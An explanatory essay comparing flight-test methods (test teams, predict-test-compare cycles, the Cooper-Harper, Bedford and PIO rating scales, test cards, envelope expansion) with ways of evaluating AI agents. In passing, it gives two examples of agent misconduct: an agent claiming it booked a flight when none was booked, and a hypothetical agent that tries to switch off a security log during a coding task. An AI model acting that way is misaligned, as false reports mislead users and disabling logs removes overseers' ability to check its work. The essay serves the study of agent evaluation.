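# Flight-Test Expert Judgment as a Method for Evaluating AI Agents

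## What flight testers do and how AI agents are evaluated

Flight testing means flying a new or modified aircraft under controlled conditions to find out how it behaves. Pilots and engineers plan each flight in advance and measure what the aircraft does. Trained pilots also rate, by fixed rules, the qualities that instruments capture poorly. AI agents are systems that pursue a task through a series of their own actions, in an aircraft, a simulator or software. Evaluators can easily count how often an agent succeeds, but the count leaves out much of what a user would want to know, and flight testing may have methods worth copying for assessing those missing qualities. In this setting, "structured expert judgment" means trained people rating by fixed rules; risk analysts also use the term for eliciting probabilities from experts.

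### The people in a flight test

A test pilot works as part of an engineering team, flying planned manoeuvres precisely and reporting faults that another pilot might adapt to without noticing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Test Pilots for Tomorrow* (2013) put the US Air Force Test Pilot School's course at 48 weeks of study and flying. At Edwards Air Force Base, a major test centre in California, *EDWARDSAFBI99-105* (2019) allows a crew with no test-pilot-school graduate to fly a medium- or high-risk test only if the approved safety package documents the exception.

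The flight test engineer works out with the pilot what each flight will measure, then processes the data to determine the result. Most companies do not require this engineer to be a pilot, according to AirlineGeeks' *How To Become a Flight Test Engineer* (2024). The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Operational Guidance* (2017) recommends that an engineer and a test pilot write the test plan together. The committee issued that guidance after a Gulfstream G650 crashed fatally on a test flight in 2011 and US investigators found, among other failings, that the company had not clearly defined each test team member's responsibilities.

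More engineers in a control room on the ground watch live measurements, and one of them, often called the test conductor, talks to the crew by radio. *Telemetry Control Room and Radio Communications*, a guideline from the Society of Flight Test Engineers, gives the standard phrases. "Cleared for" authorises the crew to go on to the next test point, a planned manoeuvre or task under stated conditions. "Stop test" ends a manoeuvre that is safe but will not yield useful data. "Abort", called three times, means safety is in doubt and the crew must recover at once. The crew, the control room or a chase aircraft flying alongside can call it.

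When a computer is flying, the team may add a safety pilot, who sits on board and can take control from the system under test. DARPA, the US defence research agency, did this in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, in which AI agents flew a modified F-16. Ordinary automation has moved pilots into a similar role. In *Flight Test in Complex Domain The Human Performance Challenge*, a talk from the Society of Experimental Test Pilots (SETP), a speaker described visiting the manufacturer Embraer, where a test conductor executes some manoeuvres while the pilot acts as a safety observer. Some teams testing uncrewed aircraft have no pilot.

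### Stages of testing and the predict-test-compare cycle

The US Air Force has long divided testing into stages. Its model for production aircraft from the late 1940s to 1958 had eight, according to *Flight-Test Transformation* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The main division today is between developmental and operational testing. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, describes developmental testing in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) as a comparison of the system with its requirements and specifications. Operational testing takes place in the field under realistic conditions, and US law defines its purpose as determining whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users". This standard limits how far testers can rely on expert judgment, since a skilled test pilot may cope with a cockpit that an ordinary crew could not handle.

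Developmental testing follows a cycle. Engineers build a model of the aircraft and use it to predict what will happen under particular conditions. The pilot flies those conditions, and the engineers compare the measurements with the prediction and correct the model before the next round. *Seeking the Proper Balance Between Simulation and Flight Test* (1999), a position paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), gives "predict-test-compare" as one name for this cycle and contrasts it with "fly-fix-fly", in which a team finds faults by flying and repairs them one by one.

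Harp, Ott and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Based Architecture for Flight Test without Test Points*, work through a small case. When a pilot moves the elevator, a control surface on the tail, the nose pitches and then settles through a quick oscillation called the short period. In a much simplified model, the natural frequency of that oscillation is

ω = √(−M_α)

where M_α is the change in pitching acceleration for each unit of change in the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. M_α is negative in a stable aircraft, because the air pushes the nose back towards where it was. An engineer can calculate it from the shapes of the wing and tail and so predict the frequency, but the prediction holds only for one combination of Mach number, air pressure, angle and elevator position. If the pilot flies a different combination, the comparison loses its value. This is where the test pilot's reputation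 for precise flying comes from.

It is also expensive. In one major Air Force programme, the structural tests took 13,500 manoeuvres to complete 2,199 test points, or about six attempts per point. Harp and colleagues, who want to replace the method, add that each completed point is only a "spot-check" of the model at one place. They are right about the cost, but the spot-checks do catch errors that testers would miss if they trusted the model. AIAA gives one example of a prediction that flight confirmed and one that it contradicted. Simulations had suggested that the Saab Gripen fighter was prone to oscillations caused by the pilot's own corrections, and a test aircraft crashed after encountering them. For the C-17 transport, predictions of a dangerous stall led to a major design decision, but flight tests then showed that the stall was less of a concern than predicted.

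The team also uses the prediction to decide when to stop. The Flight Test Safety Committee advises stopping the test if results do not match expectations, even if the aircraft seems to be flying well. It also advises holding planned "control gate" reviews, at which specialists compare results with predictions before the team moves on to tests that depend on those results. Someone has to decide how large a mismatch justifies stopping, and Jurado and McGehee (2022), in *Outcome-Based Framework for Online Model Validation and Risk Awareness*, observe that the thresholds in use are subjective and come from organisations' habits. Flight testing therefore relies on expert judgment well before any pilot fills in a rating.

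### How evaluators score AI agents

Developers usually test agents on a suite of tasks. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. The transcript is the full record of what the agent did. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end, which can differ from the agent's own account. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. This definition of a task does not include a prediction of how the agent will behave, so testers have no stated expectation to compare with what it does.

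In one of the guide's examples, a simple programming task, the agent must fix a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. An automated grader can run tests that submit an empty password and check that the system refuses it. A second AI model can read the new code and grade its quality against a written rubric, or a human programmer can review the work.

Automated grading is fast, cheap and repeatable, and it produces most of the well-known scores, but those scores are only as reliable as the tests behind them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks, in which five experienced engineers reviewed each task that an automatic filter had flagged. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests failed correct solutions because they required details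 that the instructions never mentioned, while others checked too little and passed incomplete solutions.

Human experts catch some of what automated tests miss. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 code changes written by AI agents from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR estimates that they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR adjusted its estimate to account for the noise in their judgments. METR does not interpret the result as a limit on what agents can do, since the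 agents had no chance to respond to feedback.

Training and narrower questions seem to help annotators agree. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer, on 305 tasks that each break into about nine subgoals. They screened and trained annotators, who then labelled which subgoal each of an agent's steps aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Two people labelling independently agreed closely, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.85 and 0.99 depending on the question. Each task took 5 to 20 hours of an annotator's time. Because expert annotation is so labour-intensive, El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, consider it unsuitable for continuous use and see its main role as calibrating methods that take less work.

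The cheaper method is increasingly to use another AI model as the judge. These judges do well on clear questions. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a model judge agreed with human judgments on 96% of 941 decisions about one agent's work, and two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the human. Wang and colleagues found more uneven results, using a 100-point measure of agreement with the human labels. Their best model judge scored 94 on whether a step completed a subgoal, against 98 for a human, but only 75 against 94 on whether a step made progress, and 62 against 92 on whether the subgoal was feasible. Humans also agreed least with one another on those last two questions. Model judges are therefore weakest at assessing work in progress, which is a large part of what a test pilot does. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes other weaknesses that judges can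 have, such as preferring the longer of two transcripts whether or not the extra steps helped, or failing to notice that an agent passed the wrong values to a tool.

### What a pass rate leaves out

Suppose an agent attempts the login task ten times and passes the tests in eight of them, a pass rate of 80%. If each trial is independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is over 99%, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.8³, or about 51%. Anthropic calls these measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can discard bad attempts, while pass^k is more useful to a company whose customers each use the agent once.

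Agents with the same average success rate across a test suite can behave very differently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency by taking the success rate p on each task, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging over the tasks. An agent that always solves eight tasks out of ten and never solves the other two scores 1, while an agent that solves every task 80% of the time scores 0.36. Both have a pass rate of 80%, but only with the first can a user learn which tasks to avoid giving it. The average also hides the severity of failures, since a formatting error and a deleted database each count as one failed task. Rabanser and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where US regulators set an explicit target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

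A pass rate also doesn't show how the agent reached its result. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest agents they tested, occasionally completed every subgoal but spent more than 50 steps on actions that served none of them.

A pass rate also doesn't show how much supervision an agent needed. Suppose two agents each fix the login flaw in eight trials out of ten while a developer watches. The developer leaves the first agent alone but has to step in twice per trial with the second, once to point it to the right file and once to stop it from switching off the security log. The second agent's successes are therefore partly the developer's work. Many automated suites avoid this problem by running the agent with nobody watching, but then they cannot show whether a short hint would have helped the agent succeed in the two failed trials.

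People supervise AI agents a good deal in real use, and the amount changes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how the company's own staff used Claude Code, its programming agent. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, while interventions, in which a person interrupts or overrides the agent, fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the number of interventions is hard to interpret on its own. Among users in general, experienced people let the agent act without approval more often than beginners did, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. A low count might mean that the agent needed little help or that nobody was paying attention, so someone has to judge how much help the task required.

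### Three proposals

Applying flight-test judgment to AI agents could mean borrowing flight testing's rating scales, its test planning, or its use of trained evaluators. Each could succeed or fail without the others.

The rating scales are attractive because they address the problem of supervision directly. The best known, the ten-point Cooper-Harper scale, measures how hard the pilot had to work as well as how well the task went. A version for agents might record how much correction a success needed. It would be useful only if different raters gave similar scores and the scores provided information that pass rates don't. A programmer or even a model judge could apply it, so it would not need test pilots.

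AI evaluators who borrowed flight testers' planning methods would write down the conditions, the expected result and the stopping limits before each trial. They would start with conditions they understand well and then move to harder ones, a practice that testers call envelope expansion. This approach could work with automated graders and without a rating scale. Michael O'Connor, a former Air Force flight test engineer, makes the case for it in *The Right Stuff for AI*. He argues by analogy, without an experiment, and acknowledges the analogy's limits: an AI system can respond differently to the same input, and one that keeps learning may have an envelope that keeps changing. Gradual expansion is much less useful if good behaviour under one set of conditions is a poor guide to behaviour under slightly harder ones.

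Of the three, the trained evaluator is the most expensive to adopt. The OSWorld-Pro annotators agreed closely, while maintainers turned down a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted. Training could explain this difference, but so could the form of the questions, since the annotators answered narrow yes-or-no questions and the maintainers made an open-ended decision. If the form of the questions explains it, ordinary programmers using a good scale might provide most of the benefit of trained evaluators. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that gives trained and untrained raters the same questions about the same agents.

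## How the Cooper-Harper and related rating scales work

Flight testers have spent decades working on the form of the questions they ask raters about handling qualities, the characteristics of an aircraft that determine how easily and precisely a pilot can perform a task with it. Early investigators each tended to write a new scale or alter an old one. Harper and Cooper's 1984 lecture, *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation*, describes a 1936 study in which pilots graded eight aircraft from A to D for "stiffness". An A meant the stiffest aircraft, which was not necessarily the best one. Without a common scale, manufacturers also had no consistent way to show the authorities that an aircraft met the rules, according to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025).

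George Cooper, of what is now NASA's Ames Research Center, published the first widely used scale in 1957. It ran from 1 to 10, with 10 labelled "unprintable". Cooper and Harper (1969), in *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, explain that pilots interpreted the 1957 scale in different ways. It mixed normal flying with emergencies in which the automatic stabilising equipment had failed, and it treated landing separately from the main mission. The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, where Robert Harper worked, had a simpler scale without the emergencies. Many pilots found its one-word descriptions unhelpful, and "fair" appeared on both sides of the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory.

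After Cooper and Harper presented a joint revision of the scale in 1966, users told them that some of its words had different connotations in the United States, England and France. "Acceptable" caused particular trouble. One airline pilot rated several simulated aircraft 5 or 6 for landing, which meant "acceptable" on the scale, but later said his airline would never accept anything worse than 4½. He had rated the aircraft as a pilot but was now speaking for the airline's management. In the 1969 version, Cooper and Harper dropped the word and asked instead whether the pilot could do the job well enough at a tolerable workload. A NATO panel adopted that version as its standard, according to the preface to NATO's edition of Cooper and Harper.

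### What the scale rates

Measuring how accurately a pilot flies is not enough to evaluate an aircraft, because pilots adapt. Cooper and Harper point out that a pilot can achieve much the same accuracy in very different aircraft by working harder in the bad ones, which leaves less attention for other duties. They call this extra effort and attention pilot compensation. A pilot's total workload, mental and physical, is this compensation plus the work the task would require in an aircraft without deficiencies. The developer who had to step in twice per trial to get the login flaw fixed was compensating in much the same sense.

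Compensation is hard to measure with instruments. In *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications*, Bailey, Jackson and colleagues (2009) consider measuring it by how much the pilot moves the controls inherently flawed. When an aircraft responds late, pilots typically make smaller inputs to avoid upsetting it, even as their mental effort grows, so the measurement would improve as the aircraft got worse. Bailey and colleagues knew of no validated measure of compensation, objective or subjective, that could replace the pilot's overall judgment.

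### The decision tree

The pilot reaches a rating by answering up to three yes-or-no questions in order.

The first question is whether the pilot can control the aircraft during the task being tested. Suppose a fighter goes into a growing oscillation during air combat and settles down as soon as the pilot gives up the fight. Harper and Cooper rate it 10, the worst score, because the task was combat and the pilot could not stay in control during it.

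If the aircraft is controllable, the pilot decides whether adequate performance is attainable with a tolerable workload. The team sets a numerical standard for adequate performance before the flight, but the pilot judges whether the workload is tolerable. A pilot can therefore answer no even after completing the task, if it took more effort than anyone should have to make in routine use. Answering no means that the deficiencies require improvement, and the pilot then gives a rating of 7, 8 or 9.

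The last question is whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. Cooper and Harper do not mean perfect, or even good. They mean good enough that the pilot wouldn't ask for a change. A no leads to a 4, 5 or 6, and a yes to a 1, 2 or 3. Only then does the pilot choose among the individual descriptions, which in slightly shortened form are these:

| Rating | The aircraft | Demands on the pilot |
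|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent, highly desirable | Compensation is not a factor in reaching desired performance |
| 2 | Good, negligible deficiencies | As for 1 |
| 3 | Fair, some mildly unpleasant deficiencies | Minimal compensation for desired performance |
| 4 | Minor but annoying deficiencies | Moderate compensation for desired performance |
| 5 | Moderately objectionable deficiencies | Considerable compensation for adequate performance |
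| 6 | Very objectionable but tolerable deficiencies | Extensive compensation for adequate performance |
| 7 | Major deficiencies | Adequate performance is out of reach at the maximum tolerable compensation, but control is not in question |
| 8 | Major deficiencies | Considerable compensation to keep control |
| 9 | Major deficiencies | Intense compensation to keep control |
| 10 | Major deficiencies | The pilot will lose control during some part of the task |

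Pilots choose a rating on a different basis in each group. Between 7 and 9, they judge how much control depends on constant correction. Between 4 and 6, they consider which performance standard they met and how much compensation it required. Between 1 and 3, there is little compensation to compare, so they rely mostly on the scale's adjectives. Engineers often call the three groups Levels 1, 2 and 3, with Level 1 (ratings 1 to 3) the best.

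Pilots may give half ratings such as 4½, but Cooper and Harper discourage 3½, 6½ and 9½ because each lets the pilot avoid answering one of the three questions. A pilot who only looks for the best-fitting row in the table also skips the questions, and so misuses the scale. Bailey and colleagues report that going through the questions in order makes ratings more consistent, which fits the idea that the form of the questions accounts for some of the agreement between raters. They base this on accumulated experience and give no controlled comparison. They also describe a computer program meant to enforce the order by showing only the part of the scale that the pilot's answers had led to. Experienced pilots disliked it because they wanted to read all the descriptions before choosing one.

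### Fixing the task and the standards first

The pilot can't answer any of the three questions until the team defines the task. Harper and Cooper compare the scale to a yardstick, whose reading is of little use unless you know which dimension it measured. The team has to specify the operation and its conditions, including the weather, the displays, any failed equipment and any other jobs that need the pilot's attention. It also sets two performance standards, desired and adequate, of which desired is the stricter. According to the checklist in the Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Handling Qualities*, standards should be quantifiable, recordable and realistic, and tasks should be repeatable and demand enough control input to stress the system.

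An easy task can hide an aircraft's faults. In aerial refuelling, a pilot who has trouble with the controls may slow the approach to the tanker to gain time, and the fault then never appears. Bailey and colleagues therefore want the team to prescribe the closing speed. They also want standards that the pilot can observe and control during the flight. For refuelling, this means judging how well the pilot holds position behind the tanker, using its lights and markings. They leave out whether fuel flows because that depends partly on the boom operator in the tanker.

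A rating applies to a particular combination of aircraft, pilot and task, and changing any of them can change the number. For example, according to Harper and Cooper, if an aircraft's nose responds 0.15 seconds late, a pilot maneuvering aggressively may hardly notice the delay, but the same pilot will start a substantial oscillation when trying to hold the nose on one point. An engineer who studies the aircraft's response without a pilot in the loop may see nothing wrong. Cooper and Harper's general rule is that pilots should rate according to their own skill and training. A team that wants to know how less experienced pilots would cope should recruit some, although teams sometimes ask a test pilot to imagine the least skilled user.

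If the standards are the same on calm and windy days, an aircraft will get a worse rating in the wind even though the aircraft itself has not changed. Harper and Cooper suggest allowing larger touchdown zones in difficult conditions, but they admit that the right size is hard to specify in advance, and they want pilots to work out the standards in practice flights before the formal ratings begin.

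### A landing worked through

The standards below are ones that Bailey and colleagues give for a landing test. The aircraft and the landings that follow are invented.

| | Desired | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown point past the start of the runway | 1,000 to 1,500 ft | 750 to 2,250 ft |
| Distance from the centreline | Within 10 ft | Within 27 ft |
| Rate of descent at touchdown | Under 4 ft per second | Under 7 ft per second |
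| Oscillation caused by the pilot's corrections | None | No stated limit |

A test pilot flies a small transport parallel to the runway but 300 feet to one side. At 200 feet above the ground she swerves to line up with the centreline, then lands. The swerve makes her use the controls firmly, since on a straight approach she might never disturb the aircraft enough to expose a fault.

She touches down 1,200 feet along the runway, 6 feet left of the centreline, descending at 3 feet per second, with no oscillation. All four results meet the desired standard. However, the aircraft keeps rolling for a moment after she centres the controls, so she has to begin each correction early. She answers yes to the first two questions and no to the third, because she would like the roll response fixed. That leaves ratings 4, 5 and 6. She gives a 4 because she reached desired performance and judges her compensation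 to have been moderate.

A second aircraft responds late when she raises or lowers the nose. Her best touchdown is at 1,900 feet, 18 feet right of the centreline, descending at 6 feet per second, which meets the adequate standard but not the desired one. She corrects the nose all the way down and has little attention for anything else. She calls the compensation extensive but still tolerable. Her answers are again yes, yes and no, and this time the rating is 6. It would have been 5 if she had called the compensation considerable.

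The pilot would have rated the first touchdown, at 1,200 feet, a 3 if she had needed only minimal compensation and wanted nothing changed. If she had needed extensive compensation to land there, no row of the table would fit, because the rows for heavy compensation mention only adequate performance. Harper and Cooper say that this case should get a 5. The pilot can check by flying again, aiming only for the adequate standard and noting how much effort that takes. Harper and Cooper also allow a 4½ for an aircraft that reaches only adequate performance but takes little effort to fly. The same touchdown point can therefore get a 3, a 4 or a 5, so a list of touchdown points would not distinguish these ratings.

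This procedure is weakest where it asks pilots to distinguish "moderate", "considerable" and "extensive" effort. Anyone can measure whether an aircraft landed inside a touchdown zone, but the choice between these words depends on the pilot's own sense of what they mean. Practice helps somewhat. Bailey and colleagues describe a typical routine with one practice run and two runs for the record, plus a third if the first two disagree. They also want new raters to fly good and bad examples beforehand so they know what heavy compensation feels like.

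### Why the number needs comments

Harper and Cooper call the pilot's comments "the backbone of the evaluation experiment". The rating shows how serious the problem is, and the comments help an engineer find it. A 6 for the second aircraft could result from a late response, heavy controls or a poor view of the runway, and each would need a different repair. Comments can also show that the objection had nothing to do with the aircraft, such as when the pilot misunderstood the task or disliked something about the simulator.

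Bailey and colleagues describe a programme in which several versions of an aircraft rolled extremely abruptly. Pilots could reach desired performance, but only with smooth, deliberate inputs that kept them from being thrown about the cockpit. Some pilots rated these versions 4 and others 7. Their comments showed that both groups had felt the same motion but disagreed about whether it warranted improvement or required it. An average of 5½ would have described neither opinion. Unless the pilots who gave a 7 considered the workload intolerable, their rating is hard to reconcile with the decision tree, because they had met the desired standard. Bailey and colleagues treat both ratings as accurate, which is reasonable for finding faults but would be a poor basis for a pass mark.

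Pilots have also corrected engineers' assumptions through their comments. In the 1940s and 1950s, research pilots flew aircraft whose responses engineers could adjust in flight. The engineers had expected that a faster short period, the quick pitching oscillation described earlier, would always be better. But when they made it very fast and well damped, pilots complained that the aircraft was oscillatory, especially when they were tracking a target. On paper, the aircraft alone was not oscillatory. Harper and Cooper recall that this complaint led engineers to model the pilot and the aircraft as a single system.

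For comments to be this useful, the pilot has to make them during the flight or immediately afterwards, and say in plain words what happened and what was difficult. Cooper and Harper advise against translating the comments into engineering terms. They also recommend that the pilot answer the same list of questions every time. Otherwise, an engineer reading the notes can't tell whether the pilot found no fault with something like speed control or forgot to mention it.

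A single rating can also hide differences between parts of a flight. Cooper and Harper warn that a rating for a whole phase tends to reflect its worst part, and that a rating for a complete flight covers so many situations that it is of little value without comments on each. They prefer separate ratings for normal operation and for each type of failure, so that the score doesn't depend on the pilot's guess about how often a failure will happen.

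### The Bedford workload scale

Because the Cooper-Harper scale mentions workload, pilots at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Bedford, England, sometimes used it to rate workload. Roscoe, in *Inflight Assessment of Workload Using Pilot Ratings and Heart Rate*, considers that a mistake. An aircraft can handle well and still leave its pilot overloaded if the weather is bad and radio traffic is constant. The Bedford scale, which researchers there developed with test pilots by trial and error, rates workload directly.

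The Bedford workload scale has the same structure as the Cooper-Harper scale, with ten ratings and three questions: whether it was possible to complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable, and whether the workload was satisfactory without reduction. But its ratings describe spare capacity, the attention the pilot has left over from the main task. At 3, the pilot has enough for every desirable additional task. At 5, additional tasks get less attention than the pilot would like, and at 6 they get little. At 7, the pilot has very little spare capacity but can certainly sustain the effort on the main task. Sustaining that effort is difficult at 8 and seriously in doubt at 9. At 10, the pilot abandons the task.

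Pilots seem to find it easier to answer "could you have done anything else at the same time?" than "how hard were you working?". Roscoe reports that even airline pilots with no experience of rating scales used the Bedford scale successfully. In the landing example, a Bedford rating would show whether the pilot of the first aircraft could also have handled a radio call during the swerve, which her Cooper-Harper rating of 4 does not show.

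Roscoe regards comparisons between pilots as invalid because ratings depend on the pilot's experience, so he uses the scale to compare one pilot's workload under different conditions. The Bedford team also recorded heart rates as a check on bias, but the ratings and heart rates agreed poorly for about one pilot in five. Roscoe suspects the heart rates were the unreliable measure in those cases, though he isn't certain.

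Small changes of wording can do real damage to a scale like this. The chart in Defense Acquisition Magazine omits the word "not" from the description of a 7, which changes the pilot's ability to keep up the effort from not in question to in question. The Cooper-Harper scale has lost text too. It was originally a two-sided card with definitions of terms such as compensation and workload on the back, but Bailey and colleagues say the back has gone missing over the years.

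### The pilot-induced oscillation scale

A pilot-induced oscillation begins with an ordinary correction, such as pulling back when the nose drops. If the aircraft responds late, the pilot sees no change and pulls harder, so the nose rises too far once the aircraft responds to both inputs. The pilot then pushes forward, sees no immediate response and pushes too hard, so the nose drops too far and the cycle repeats.

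The scale for this problem has six levels. Cooper and Harper print a version of it for classifying pilots' comments and warn readers not to confuse its numbers with ratings from their own scale.

| Level | What happens | What the pilot has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pilot has no tendency to cause unwanted motions | Nothing |
| 2 | Unwanted motions tend to follow abrupt manoeuvres or tight control | Prevent or stop them by technique |
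| 3 | Abrupt manoeuvres or tight control easily cause unwanted motions | Sacrifice some performance or make considerable effort |
| 4 | Abrupt manoeuvres or tight control tend to start oscillations | Control less tightly or abandon the task |
| 5 | Abrupt manoeuvres or tight control tend to start growing oscillations | Let go of the stick or hold it still |
| 6 | A disturbance or normal control may start growing oscillations | Let go of the stick or hold it still |

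The oscillation scale records what triggers the oscillation and how to end it, which a Cooper-Harper rating does not. The remedy matters because it can go against the pilot's instinct. At a Cooper-Harper rating of 9, the pilot keeps control through intense effort, but at levels 5 and 6 of the oscillation scale, continued effort drives the oscillation and the pilot recovers by stopping. An aircraft that is safe when flown gently may also reach level 5 as soon as someone flies it urgently, which is a good reason to include the swerve in the landing test.

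Bailey and colleagues include "No PIO" in the desired standard for landing so that a lucky touchdown during an oscillation does not count as desired performance. If the pilot of the first aircraft had landed at the same spot while her own corrections were rocking the wings, she could not have rated the aircraft a 4.

All three scales are ordinal, so their numbers give an order but not equal distances. A 6 for oscillation does not mean twice as bad as a 3. For the same reason, averages of several pilots' ratings need to be treated with caution.

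### When a computer does the flying

The scales assume that the person giving the rating was at the controls. Bailey and colleagues, writing for designers of highly automated spacecraft, still use the Cooper-Harper scale by testing the moments when a person takes over. First, pilots fly by hand every task the automation will perform, to learn what it has to do and what information they need to monitor it. Next, they take over from automation that is working properly, and either finish the task or hand it back. Finally, the automation fails and they have to finish without it. These tests can show that a takeover is manageable, but they don't measure how well the automation was flying beforehand.

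Defense Acquisition Magazine identifies the same gap. The existing scales evaluate a human and a machine as a team, so the ratings partly reflect the pilot's skill, judgment and creativity. In late 2025, the magazine reported no known scale made specifically for testing aircraft with AI systems. The Pilot Intervention Rating Scale is one attempt to create such a scale.

Roscoe found the Bedford scale most valuable when the pilot was flying a demanding task by hand or expected to take control at short notice. Ratings from pilots who were only monitoring were less valuable. Supervising an AI agent is mostly monitoring, so the scale may be less useful there, even though a supervisor's spare capacity is worth knowing whatever the agent is doing.

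## Test cards and envelope expansion, and their limits for learned systems

Engineers learn little from pilot ratings unless the team chose the test points well. The team chooses these points before the flight and writes them on test cards, each of which gives the instructions for one or more points.

### What a test card contains

*Card Creation and Approval* includes a real card for landings with one hydraulic system out of action. The card begins with its purpose, to demonstrate the landing distance in that condition, and cites the regulations behind it. It specifies the approach speed, weight, flaps, landing gear and anti-skid brakes. The instruments must record 400 samples per second, and the crew needs three good runs at each of two flap settings. During the final approach, the crew checks that the brake temperatures are below a stated figure.

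*Test Point Flow*, a guide to structuring test points, divides each one into phases with entry and exit criteria. In the setup, the crew brings the aircraft to the right conditions. In the procedure, they carry out the actions that produce the data, and in the recovery they return to normal flight. A later version of the guide, *Test Run Flow*, lists these phases from top to bottom on the card. When several runs share a card, it also includes the setup and recovery between them, so the crew has less to improvise.

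The invented card below covers the short period, the quick pitching oscillation described earlier, in a small jet whose oscillations die out more slowly at higher speeds. Engineers describe this decay with a damping ratio, ζ. At 0 the oscillation never dies out, and at 1 the nose returns to rest without overshooting. In between, each swing is exp(−2πζ/√(1−ζ²)) times the size of the one before, which is about a tenth when ζ is 0.34 and more than a quarter when it is 0.20.

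| Part of the card | Contents |
|---|---|
| Objective | Measure the damping ratio of the short period at 300 knots |
| Entry conditions | 15,000 ft (±200), 300 knots (±5), wings level, gear and flaps up, smooth air, results from 275 knots reviewed |
| Prediction | Damping ratio of 0.34; accept 0.30 to 0.38 |
| Steps | 1. Trim the aircraft and call "on condition". 2. Pull the stick back one inch, push it forward one inch, then centre it. 3. Leave the stick alone for five seconds. 4. Wait for the call "condition complete". 5. Repeat until there are three good runs. |
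| Limits | 315 knots, 2.5 times the force of gravity, no lower than 12,000 ft |
| Stop criteria | Any limit exceeded, a growing oscillation, loss of telemetry, or a damping ratio below 0.20 |
| Data | Airspeed, pitch rate, stick and elevator position at 100 samples per second; the pilot's comments |

The two calls in the steps come from *Standard Calls MFTC r2*. "Condition complete" means the control room has its data and the crew can go on to the next point. The list also includes calls for particular dangers, such as "push, push, push" in stall testing, which means the wing is at too steep an angle to the airflow and the pilot must lower the nose immediately. After an abort, nobody discusses what happened until the aircraft is back in a safe configuration.

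The crew also goes over the cards on the ground. According to *Flight Briefings*, the test conductor reviews the primary and alternate cards, the operating limits, the abort criteria and the exact words for calling an abort. Settling these beforehand keeps the team from arguing about a limit while the aircraft is approaching it.

### Working outwards from known conditions

In envelope expansion, the practice that O'Connor wants AI evaluators to borrow, the team moves in steps from familiar conditions towards the limits. For the invented jet, the team might plan points at 250, 275, 300, 325 and 350 knots, and use gentle stick inputs before sharp ones. The plan is reviewed before the flight. In the template *Flight Readiness Review FRR 2 2012* (2012), for example, a presenter explains the "build-up strategy".

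Suppose the first three points give these results:

| Speed (knots) | Predicted damping ratio | Measured damping ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 275 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 325 | 0.30 | Not yet flown |

After 275 knots, the team continues because the measurement is close to the prediction. At 300 knots, if the 0.29 came from a single run in which the pilot drifted to 308 knots, the team would repeat that run. But if three good runs agree on 0.29, the team should stop, even though the result is well above the limit of 0.20 and the pilot may have noticed nothing wrong.

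Stopping is justified because the damping ratio is falling faster with each step. It fell by 0.05 over the first step and by 0.08 over the second. If it falls by 0.11 over the next, it will be 0.18 at 325 knots, which is below the limit, whereas the original model predicted 0.30, comfortably above it. The engineers now have to correct the model, and the team might then resume with a smaller step, to 310 knots. If the accepted range had been slightly wider than 0.30 to 0.38, the team could have continued without stopping.

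All of this assumes that the points already flown are a good guide to the next one. A simple inequality makes the assumption precise. Suppose the engineers are confident that the damping ratio cannot fall by more than L for each extra knot. If they have measured ζ and must stay above a minimum ζ_min, they can safely increase the speed by any step Δ that satisfies

Δ ≤ (ζ − ζ_min) / L

With ζ = 0.29, ζ_min = 0.20 and L = 0.004, the largest safe step is about 22 knots, so the planned 25 would be slightly too large. Engineers get L from physics and the earlier test points. Aircraft sometimes change abruptly, as when a wing stalls and loses lift, but engineers know roughly where to expect a stall and can take smaller steps near it. Without any estimate of L, they can't use the inequality to find a safe step.

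### Why build-up becomes "tricky"

In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek (2022) argues that this assumption already holds less well for modern aircraft. Javorsek, then an Air Force colonel who directed the F-35's US operational test team, compares envelope expansion on the F-35 and the P-38, a Second World War fighter. The P-38's subsystems were largely separate and engineers could predict its behaviour, so build-up worked. The F-35's subsystems are interconnected and its behaviour is harder to predict, so it needs more test points and the build-up approach becomes "tricky".

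Much of the argument depends on how large the surprises can be. Javorsek calls a system "complicated" if engineers can model it from physics and a few bounded assumptions, with prediction errors that follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). He calls it "complex" if they have no model, only a qualitative one, or one that depends on assumptions instead of first principles. Errors in a complex system may follow a power law.

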